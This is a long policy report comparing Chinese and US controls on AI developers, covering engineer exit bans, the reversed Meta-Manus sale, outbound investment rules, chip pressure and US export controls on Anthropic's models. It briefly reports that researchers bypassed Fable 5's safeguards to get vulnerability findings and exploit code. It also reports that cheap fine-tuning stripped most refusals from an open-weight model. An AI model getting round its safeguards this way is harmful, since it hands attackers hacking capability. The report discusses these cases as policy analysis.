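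General figures on exit bans do not help to estimate how often the state restricts travel by AI engineers, founders and their families. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025 and found a tenfold increase over five years. Those verdicts come from many kinds of legal case, and the count would not include a ban that a ministry imposed on an engineer without going to court.

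### The founders of Manus

The best-known individual case involves the founders of Manus, which moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. According to ThePrint, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country while investigating the sale. CISTEC cites March 2026 reports of an exit ban on the chief executive. These may be partial accounts of the same restrictions.

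If the reports are accurate, this was a formal exit ban rather than a requirement to seek approval. It came months before the new regulation took effect, so officials must have used an older power. The ban seems to have been aimed at this particular case, since keeping the founders in China let investigators question them and gave the government leverage over a deal it opposed. Moving the company's headquarters to Singapore did not protect founders who were still in China or had returned there.

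By late September Meta had begun to undo the purchase by separating the two companies' operations and data systems, according to Newtalk. It is not publicly known whether the founders may now travel. Bloomberg's sources said the wider plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily linked to Manus, and Newtalk notes there is no evidence that the case led directly to the family rule.

### What the restrictions are meant to prevent

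Bloomberg's sources name preventing leaks more clearly than any other purpose of the restrictions. Asia Times (2026) likewise interprets the exit regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from passing on know-how in industries under export control. This purpose helps explain why officials might let DeepSeek publish its weights but restrict its engineers. It also fits Arcesati's suggestion that officials may worry mainly about losing know-how.

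Travel restrictions do little to stop a determined leaker, who can send a file or explain a method in a video call. They work better against recruitment, because an American company that wants an engineer in its office usually needs that person to leave China, and officials who control each trip can make this much harder. The Globe and Mail story attributes the restrictions on senior engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching them, although it reports that officials had prevented the engineers from travelling, which goes further than the approval requirement Bloomberg described.

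Fear of detention abroad could explain the 2025 advice to avoid the United States. Canada's arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018, at Washington's request, is an obvious precedent. Detention is a less convincing reason to require approval for foreign travel in general, because the risk is small in most countries.

The family rule makes most sense as a way to discourage people from moving abroad. Executives' spouses and children are unlikely to know how to train a language model, so requiring approval for even their short trips does little to prevent technical leaks. But an executive is less likely to stay abroad permanently if the family cannot follow. Officials have not explained the rule, and they may also worry that foreign governments will put pressure on relatives.

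### The effects on hiring, research and cooperation

The restrictions could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. According to ThePrint, engineers with international ambitions may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Engineers may not be free to leave once they are important enough to be on the list, so it is safest to go before then. This incentive is strongest for promising junior engineers who are not yet on the list, because officials plan to add more names and select people by importance.

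The restrictions also make it harder to hire from abroad. A Chinese researcher with a doctorate from an American university might have offers from Alibaba and a company in California. Before the restrictions, taking the job at Alibaba did not rule out moving back to the United States a few years later. Now it might, and the researcher's spouse and children could also need permission to travel. Alibaba would have to offer more money or more interesting work to compensate. Some researchers will return anyway, for family reasons or because they prefer life in China.

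Much of China's elite AI workforce emerged after the launch of ChatGPT, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups, according to Bloomberg's account in ThePrint. Private companies therefore have the most to lose, and officials could no longer rely on older travel controls, which applied mainly to state companies, prominent academics and fields such as nuclear science. There do not seem to be public figures on how many researchers have left China, or decided not to return, because of the restrictions. Figures on where Chinese AI researchers work would not be enough to show the restrictions' effect, since American visa policy and salaries also influence where they choose to work.

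*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a story from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher named Li at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies who expects talent flows to split. Li thinks elite researchers and founders may still have the money and contacts to move between countries, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less. China's approval system could have the opposite effect on Chinese citizens, because it targets the elite first. Li argues more persuasively that the "tacit layer", the practical knowledge people pass on by working together, will stop moving.

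People pass on some of that knowledge at conferences. A researcher who cannot get travel approval in time can still publish a paper or give a talk online, but will miss the conversations in which colleagues compare failed experiments and discuss jobs. Officials worried about leaks would welcome this, but the researcher's company also loses access to what foreign colleagues know. Chinese researchers may then find publishing weights more attractive, as one of the ways they can still build a reputation abroad without travelling.

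Safety research could suffer in a similar way. The people a foreign testing institute would most want to meet are those who know most about how a Chinese frontier model behaves in training, and they are likely to be on the list. Online meetings and conferences in China can replace some of these contacts, and officials may readily approve trips for government talks, but informal exchanges are more vulnerable. An engineer who wants to tell foreign colleagues about an unexpected failure in a new model has to consider whether the trip will be approved and whether the explanation might count as an unauthorised transfer of technology.

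## State control over foreign ownership, relocation and chips

Travel approval requirements can keep an engineer in China, but a founder may try to move the whole company. Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta. The Chinese government reversed the sale and, about five weeks later, published rules that make such moves much harder. It uses these powers to control who may own a developer and where the developer may move. Separately, official pressure over chips has probably delayed at least one model.

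### The sale of Manus and its reversal

Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect Technology, developed the early version of Manus, according to *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, Chambers' legal analysis of the case. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte., had existed since about 2023, so the offshore structure was in place before Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. Over the next two months, the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark.

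In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It also cut most of its Chinese team and stopped serving users in China, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

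On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it would work with other departments to assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, overseas investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The NDRC opened a security review the same month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Officials also reportedly told two Manus executives not to leave China, which the Wall Street Journal described as guidance, not a formal exit ban.

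The NDRC's security review office prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus on 27 April and ordered the parties to withdraw it. Its one-sentence decision gives no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) identifies the acquisition as the first completed deal that China has ordered undone under its security review rules for foreign investment.

Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus was slow because Meta had already begun to build Manus's technology into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In June, early investors including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

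On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It would delete the data that certain users had generated since 29 December, when it announced the sale, after letting them make backups (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). By early September its original founders were running it independently, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Even if shares are returned and user records deleted, Meta's engineers will still know what they saw in the intervening months.

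Manus's current ownership is less clear. 杨 cites a Nikkei report that Tencent would take over Meta's shares and become the largest shareholder. An unnamed source told a Chinese outlet that regulators were leading the change and that Tencent would remain an outside investor with a minority stake. If this single source is right, officials helped choose the new owners as well as removing the old one.

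### The legal ground for reaching a company in Singapore

The NDRC acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. They cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including deals that give a foreigner actual control of a business in key technologies or important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology counts as control, even without a majority of the shares.

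A full review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, or 105 in all, and officials can extend the last stage. They can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before it.

The difficulty is that Meta, an American company, was buying a Singaporean one. Chambers finds a likely answer in the decision's wording, which refers to acquiring the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. On this reading, the project began in China and the same product, technology and team then moved to Singapore, so Meta was investing indirectly in something Chinese when it took control of the project.

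This is a lawyer's reconstruction, and the NDRC has not confirmed it. The day after the order, Trivium China (2026) wrote that the basis for jurisdiction remained unexplained. One weakness in the reconstruction is that the law covers investment activity within China, but Manus had closed its Chinese operations months before the sale. Officials would have to argue that enough of the business remained in China, or that its move abroad was part of the deal. They have not said how much connection to China is enough for the law to apply, so a founder who left several years ago cannot tell whether a sale to an American buyer would be safe.

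A security review suited officials better than other laws would have. O'Melveny points out that export and data rules do not let officials undo a change of ownership. Merger control allows them to intervene, but it requires evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision. A security review requires no published reasons, and nobody can appeal the result to a court or a higher agency.

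Chambers argues that the parties still have some protection, because they can consult officials, change the deal or accept conditions before a decision. It infers that the ban probably followed a failed negotiation. That is plausible, but there is no public record of such talks with Meta or Manus.

No authority has published a finding that Manus broke export or data rules, and no public evidence shows that its technology fell within the narrow AI entry in the export catalogue at the time. Even so, Zhou thinks concerns about technology and data contributed to the ban, which is likely.

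Trivium China also said it was unclear how Beijing could have enforced the order if Meta had ignored it. Meta complied anyway. It sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, and the founders had ties to China, so both had something to lose.

### The overseas investment rules of July 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's regulation on overseas investment on 5 May 2026, eight days after the Manus order, and it took effect on 1 July. According to an official question-and-answer text, the State Council had put legislation on the subject in its 2025 work plan, and the Justice Ministry consulted more than 100 bodies in three rounds. The regulation therefore cannot have been a response to the order alone, but it deals with most of the steps that Manus took.

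Xinhua's unofficial English version of the *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* defines overseas investment broadly, as contributing money, assets or other interests, or providing a guarantee, in return for ownership, control or management rights abroad. Investors include individuals living in China. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) describes the inclusion of individuals, such as founders, as perhaps the most significant change, because earlier rules applied mainly to companies and other organisations.

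Suppose a founder in Hangzhou wants to move a small AI company to Singapore and later sell it.

| Founder's step | How the regulation applies |
|---|---|
| Puts code or shares into a new Singapore company | Counts as overseas investment and may need approval or a filing |
| Sends engineers to Singapore, or trains staff there | Forbidden if this transfers technology on the prohibited list; needs permission if the technology is restricted |
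| Lets the Singapore office use restricted technology or related data from China | Needs permission |
| Sells the Singapore company to an American buyer | Officials may review the sale if it could affect national security |

The rule in the second row closes a gap in the older rules, which Morrison Foerster says concentrated on formal transfers, such as a licence or a delivery of source code, and did not explicitly regulate the relocation of engineers. Article 13 now treats sending staff, remote guidance and training as possible ways of exporting technology, but only when the technology is already under export control. A founder with an ordinary shopping app could still move the engineers without an export licence.

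The October draft of the export catalogue would give the investment regulation much more effect on AI companies. According to 荣, the regulation governs what companies do with their people and shares, while the catalogue defines which technology counts. The draft adds high-performance agents, the kind of product Manus makes. Separately, a company that owns a technology on the draft list must already register if it comes under foreign control.

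The regulation does not ban offshore holding companies, which Chinese start-ups have long used to raise foreign money. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) describes the regulation as the clearest legal basis yet for reviewing what some practitioners call a "Singapore Wash", in which a company sheds its Chinese identity by moving abroad. Morrison Foerster adds that officials can treat a series of steps as a single arrangement. A company that moves its headquarters one year and finds an American buyer the next may therefore still face review.

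An investor who skips a required approval or filing risks a modest fine of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the amount invested, rising to between 0.5 and 1 per cent if they do not correct the problem. The maximum fine on an investment of 2 billion dollars would be 20 million dollars. A founder's own investment may be far smaller than the eventual sale price, which would make the fine smaller too. Officials can also impose more serious penalties, including confiscating illegal gains, forcing the investor to dispose of the shares and banning further overseas investment for up to three years.

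Companies that left before July 2026 are in an uncertain position. The NDRC published more detailed draft measures in August, and lawyers told Futures Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that investors would not have to file for investments they already held, because the draft had no retroactive clause. But the State Council's regulation also covers the reinvestment and sale of assets obtained through earlier investments. A founder who moved in 2024 may therefore not have to file retroactively but still face a security review when selling the company. Morrison Foerster also warns that officials might review deals that have already closed.

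By July, officials had begun investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to sources cited by Reuters in The Straits Times. Reuters did not name the other start-ups.

The final NDRC measures took effect on 1 December 2026. An NDRC official told Xinhua that investors must now submit annual reports, and that their duty to report serious problems abroad covers a foreign country's demands for technology, data or the sale of shares. A Chinese developer with a foreign subsidiary would therefore have to tell Chinese officials if a foreign government demanded its technology. In June, Morrison Foerster found no published filing thresholds, timetable or criteria for the new security review.

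### Limits on foreign funding

No published Chinese rule bans foreign investment in AI developers as such. The security review applies to sensitive deals that give a foreign investor control, so a small passive stake should normally fall outside the filing requirement. An American fund with 8 per cent of a lab, a board seat and a veto over technical decisions would be more likely to have to file, because the definition of control includes influence over technology.

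*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that in April 2026 the NDRC said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly from the United States. Officials reportedly brought up limits on who may fund AI start-ups at their summer meetings with developers. TechRepublic, summarising the Financial Times, also describes a proposal to tighten oversight of foreign acquisitions, particularly in agentic AI. No general ban seems to have followed, and the proposals may have changed or lapsed.

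Chinese developers can still raise money from foreigners through the stock market. MiniMax trades in Hong Kong, and 荣 reports that Moonshot plans to list there in the first quarter of 2027. Beijing probably finds a listing more acceptable than a sale to Meta, because a listing brings in many small investors who cannot move the company abroad.

Since January 2025, the US Treasury has also prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. If an American fund turns down a Chinese lab, it is therefore hard to know whether Chinese or US rules were the reason.

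### State shareholders and the Party

State money becomes more important as foreign investors withdraw. State-linked investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 per cent a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). These figures cover every industry and do not show who controls a particular AI lab.

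The state AI fund owns about 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Its stake carries voting rights, but far too few votes to decide anything. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block major decisions such as a merger. The state reportedly put in much more money in the second round, but through a partnership that Liang Wenfeng controls, so the investment does not give it a proportionate say in when DeepSeek publishes a model.

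A small stake can carry special rights. In 2021 a company owned by three state entities took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in mainland China and appointed one of its three directors. TikTok has said the arrangement was a condition for Chinese media licences. The director can see board papers and raise objections, which is more than a 1 per cent shareholder could normally do, but the other two directors can outvote the state's appointee. The stake is in the subsidiary, not in ByteDance's parent company in the Cayman Islands. Unless an unpublished agreement adds a veto, the stake gives the state information and a say in board discussions, but not control.

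Chinese company law also requires private companies to let Party members form an organisation and to support its activities. ByteDance has a Party committee. The law gives such a committee no vote on a private company's products, and there is little public evidence about what Party organisations do inside AI developers. Officials may also use them to pass on their wishes informally.

None of these ownership powers is known to have changed the date or form of a model release. Even the Manus order, which removed the company's owner, did not stop the company from serving customers worldwide. Publishing weights does not by itself give a developer an interest in a foreign company, so the investment regulation does not cover an ordinary upload to Hugging Face.

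The main effect is to keep developers in China, where other rules apply to them. If a frontier lab could move its staff, code and founders to Singapore without permission, it could develop its next model there, and MOFCOM would have a much weaker claim that the model was Chinese technology. Restricting such moves protects the export rules and officials' informal influence over companies that need their goodwill.

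### Chips and the timing of models

Official direction on chips can affect a release more immediately, because it can disrupt a model's training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors after the success of R1 that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them but could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (answering users' requests).

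One of the newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. Other factors probably contributed. The same report mentioned slow data labelling, and The Information had reported in June that Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the word "encouraged" does not make clear how free DeepSeek was to refuse.

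Immature chips cause more problems in training than in inference. Training requires thousands of processors to work in step for weeks, and a slow connection or a crash in one part can delay the rest. Inference consists of many small jobs, so an operator can move a job from a faulty machine to another. This explains why DeepSeek could use Huawei's chips for inference but not for training. DeepSeek later worked with Huawei and Cambricon on running V4, but that work does not show which chips trained the model.

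Beijing has also discouraged purchases from Nvidia. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported official guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only domestic AI chips. Neither report linked the instructions to the delay of any particular model.

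American export controls also cause chip shortages, which are easy to confuse with those caused by Chinese policy. Chinese policy is responsible when the CAC tells companies not to buy a chip that Washington allows to be sold, but if Washington forbids the sale, Chinese developers lack the chip whatever Beijing wants. Both causes affected R2. DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's chips led to the failed training runs, but American controls had limited the supply of Nvidia chips it could return to.

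Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026. A chip shortage alone seems to explain this, since there are no reports that officials had steered the company towards unsuitable chips.

Chinese export rules for chip designs could add a new constraint. TechRepublic reported that in July 2026 officials asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. The October draft is less explicit. According to 荣, it would restrict transfers of advanced processor and memory designs, including those for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, but not sales of finished chips. If officials counted sending a design to a factory in Taiwan as a transfer, Alibaba would need a licence to have its processors made there. If they refused one, it would have fewer chips for training Qwen.

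## The American case, and one model followed through both systems

The US government controls chips more tightly than models, but it has twice tried to control models. In January 2025 it wrote a general rule on model weights, which it dropped before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it sent a private letter to Anthropic, which then took its two newest models offline worldwide. But the White House and some members of Congress want American developers to publish more weights, because so many American companies now build on Chinese models.

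### The Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required licences to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for allies, and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (Du, 2025), BIS feared that even weights sent to an ally could end up in China. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips.

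Open weights were exempt because BIS thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat. A closed lab could therefore have escaped the licence requirement by releasing its weights to everyone, including China. Export controls only protect technology that others lack, so they cannot protect weights that anyone can already download.

MOFCOM's October 2026 draft uses the same figure, 10^26, as one of its criteria. Under the draft, a Chinese lab above the limit would need an automatic licence to publish its weights, whereas an American lab would have needed no licence.

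Companies had 120 days to comply. On 13 May 2025, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found its form unclear, and no new rule on weights seems to have followed. BIS drafted a new rule on chips, but the administration withdrew it in March 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

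### The company's limits and the government's

Anthropic itself set the first limits on Mythos. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. No known government order required this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had decided no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release.

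Less than three months later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, used classifiers (smaller AI systems) to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government intervened three days after the release.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
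| 2 June | President Trump | Ordered a voluntary system for testing models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Required a licence for any foreign national's access to either model |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Switched both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | Exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement |
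| 30 June | Commerce Department | Lifted the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restored Fable 5 worldwide |

### Eighteen days of export controls

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, though its older models stayed online.

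The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code. If so, the government was denying foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

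Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to deal with the problem and had lost the administration's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests.

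The government and Anthropic were also on bad terms. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials had singled the company out. But two weeks after the letter, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

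Anthropic trained a new classifier to get the controls lifted. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, which stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. However, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations that the government had approved, and was still working with officials on access for other partners at home and abroad. After 30 June, therefore, Anthropic's own policy and its talks with the government kept Mythos restricted, without any export licence requirement.

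### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce based the letter on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS privately inform a company that it needs a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has often sent such "is informed" letters about chips bound for China, but Just Security found no precedent for one this broad.

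Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two main weaknesses in the legal case. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian office worker. BIS also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

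Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines foreigners' use of the model inside the United States. Under the regulations, this use counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code.

Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay compares this with reconstructing source code from the machine-readable version of a program, which is laborious but possible. Even so, the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but it may underrate Commerce's case because distillation is more than a theoretical danger. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale.

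The essay accepts that weights themselves are probably technology under the regulations, so Commerce would have had a stronger legal case if it had stopped Anthropic from sending weights abroad.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. No ruling on the question appears to be public. Kessler also told the House committee that BIS had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications.

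### Testing before release

American law does not generally require a developer to let the government test a model before launch. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed some testing and reporting duties, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. OpenAI and Anthropic have still let the Commerce Department test their models before release since 2024, and the James Madison Institute reports that many other leading labs later agreed to do the same.

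Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a more formal system. After classified tests of a model's hacking ability, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose trusted partners who will receive the model early. Under the order, this period comes before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release as news stories often say, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

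An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had withdrawn a previous version because it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the final order, the testing section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Another analysis in Just Security notes that the president could not have created a licence this way anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

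The agencies finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models it covers. The government has also refused to release it in a freedom of information lawsuit. The framework is seven pages long, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which links to Bot Mutiny's coverage of the case.

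Open-source developers were largely absent from the framework's preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They may need the rules more than anyone, because a lab cannot withdraw weights it has already uploaded if officials object after launch, as OpenAI can with a hosted model.

Critics on the left and right call the system de facto licensing, and their best evidence is GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned a general launch, but on 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the general launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center opposes the administration on many subjects, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What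 Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the system amounts to licensing.

Kessler's testimony supports them. When he was asked what would make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. In the summer of 2026, the system therefore worked much like licensing for the strongest closed models, even though no law created a licence. How officials treat less capable or open-weight models is harder to judge because the framework is secret.

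Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to give the government explicit power to stop unsafe releases through a transparent process. The Center mentions two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and would add court review and possibly a congressional override.

### Pressure to publish

The Trump administration also promotes open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers but calls on the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. The plan gives commercial and scientific reasons, such as letting start-ups build products without depending on one supplier, and the geopolitical reason that open models may become global standards. Its proposed measures are modest, mainly better access to computing power for start-ups and academics and help for small businesses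 that want to adopt open models.

A related export programme has more formal procedures. For 90 days from 1 April 2026, groups of American companies could propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models and security tools for sale abroad, according to Fudan University. The Commerce Secretary leads the selection. The programme aims to make foreign governments and companies depend on American technology, and that aim does not require anyone to publish model weights.

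Congress is more worried about Chinese models in the United States. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

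Their case studies show how deeply some American companies rely on Chinese weights. Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

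The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment Congress later paid billions to remove. Their 12 recommendations, none of which is law, include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The chairmen warn that someone can cheaply strip the safeguards from Chinese weights, citing a case in which $4,400 of computing reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's (Z.ai's) newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. This argument is a problem for their own proposal, because an equally capable American open-weight model would probably have the same weakness. American weights would address worries about hidden Chinese influence and dependence on Chinese suppliers, but criminals could misuse them just as easily.

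### The same model in Hangzhou and San Francisco

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou and a lab in San Francisco each finish the same model. It has 2.5 trillion parameters, ranks in the global top ten, and is good at programming but not exceptional at hacking. Neither lab used sensitive state data. The Chinese draft would cover the model based on either its size or its ranking.

The withdrawn American rule might not have covered the model. If it uses 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it has 137.5 billion active parameters. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 137.5 billion × 30 trillion = 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the rule's 10^26 limit. The lab would need about 121 trillion tokens to reach the limit. A San Francisco lab with plenty of chips might well train the model on far more than 30 trillion tokens, which would be harder for a Hangzhou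 lab.

The table shows the position in early December 2026, with the draft Chinese rules marked as such.

| Channel | Country | Who decides, and on what basis | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic app | China | CAC, under the Interim Measures | About two months in Beijing; no deadline | No special procedure |
| Domestic app | US | The developer; the government may test it under the June order | Up to 30 days if the developer takes part | None under the order |
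| Foreign API access | China | The developer; outside the draft export controls | No wait | Nothing to appeal |
| Foreign API access | US | The developer, unless Commerce sends an export control letter | No wait; a letter can take effect at once | Talks with Commerce, or a lawsuit |
| Open weights | China | The developer, after registering with MOFCOM; under the draft, MOFCOM grants an automatic licence | Six days or less in the two known cases | Registration has no stated grounds for refusal |
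| Open weights | US | The developer, unless Commerce sends a letter before the upload | No wait | A lawsuit, probably with a free speech claim |
| Private foreign installation | China | The developer, after registering with MOFCOM; under the draft, MOFCOM decides on a licence | Up to 45 working days for a licence | Reconsideration or a lawsuit |
| Private foreign installation | US | The developer, within general limits on users and destinations, unless Commerce sends a letter | No wait, or about 90 days for a licence | Talks with Commerce, or a lawsuit |

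The Hangzhou lab has to satisfy officials about what its model says before launching a domestic app, while the San Francisco lab can launch one without asking permission. But if Commerce sent the San Francisco lab a letter like Anthropic's, the lab would have to identify the app's users who are foreign nationals living in the United States or close the app to everyone. China's export rules would not force the Hangzhou lab to close its domestic app in this way.

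The two systems differ most on foreign API access. MOFCOM has deliberately left it out of its draft, while the American government's only known mandatory limits on a released model applied to it. For two and a half weeks in June 2026, a German company could buy access to Moonshot's Kimi but not to Anthropic's Fable.

The Hangzhou lab has to register before publishing the weights, but the San Francisco lab does not. American export rules exclude software that is already widely available, so Commerce would have to act before the upload. It would have a stronger case for treating weights as technology than it had for Fable's answers. But it would also be stopping a publication, which American courts allow only in extreme cases, and they might require proof of an imminent threat to national security. There is no public record of Commerce trying this with open weights.

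The draft Chinese rules would affect private installations most. If a bank in Singapore wanted the closed model on its own servers, MOFCOM would have up to 30 working days to assess the technology and 15 more to check the signed contract, under the 2001 regulation on technology trade. The American lab would normally need no licence to supply the same bank, because no general rule on model weights replaced the Diffusion Rule.

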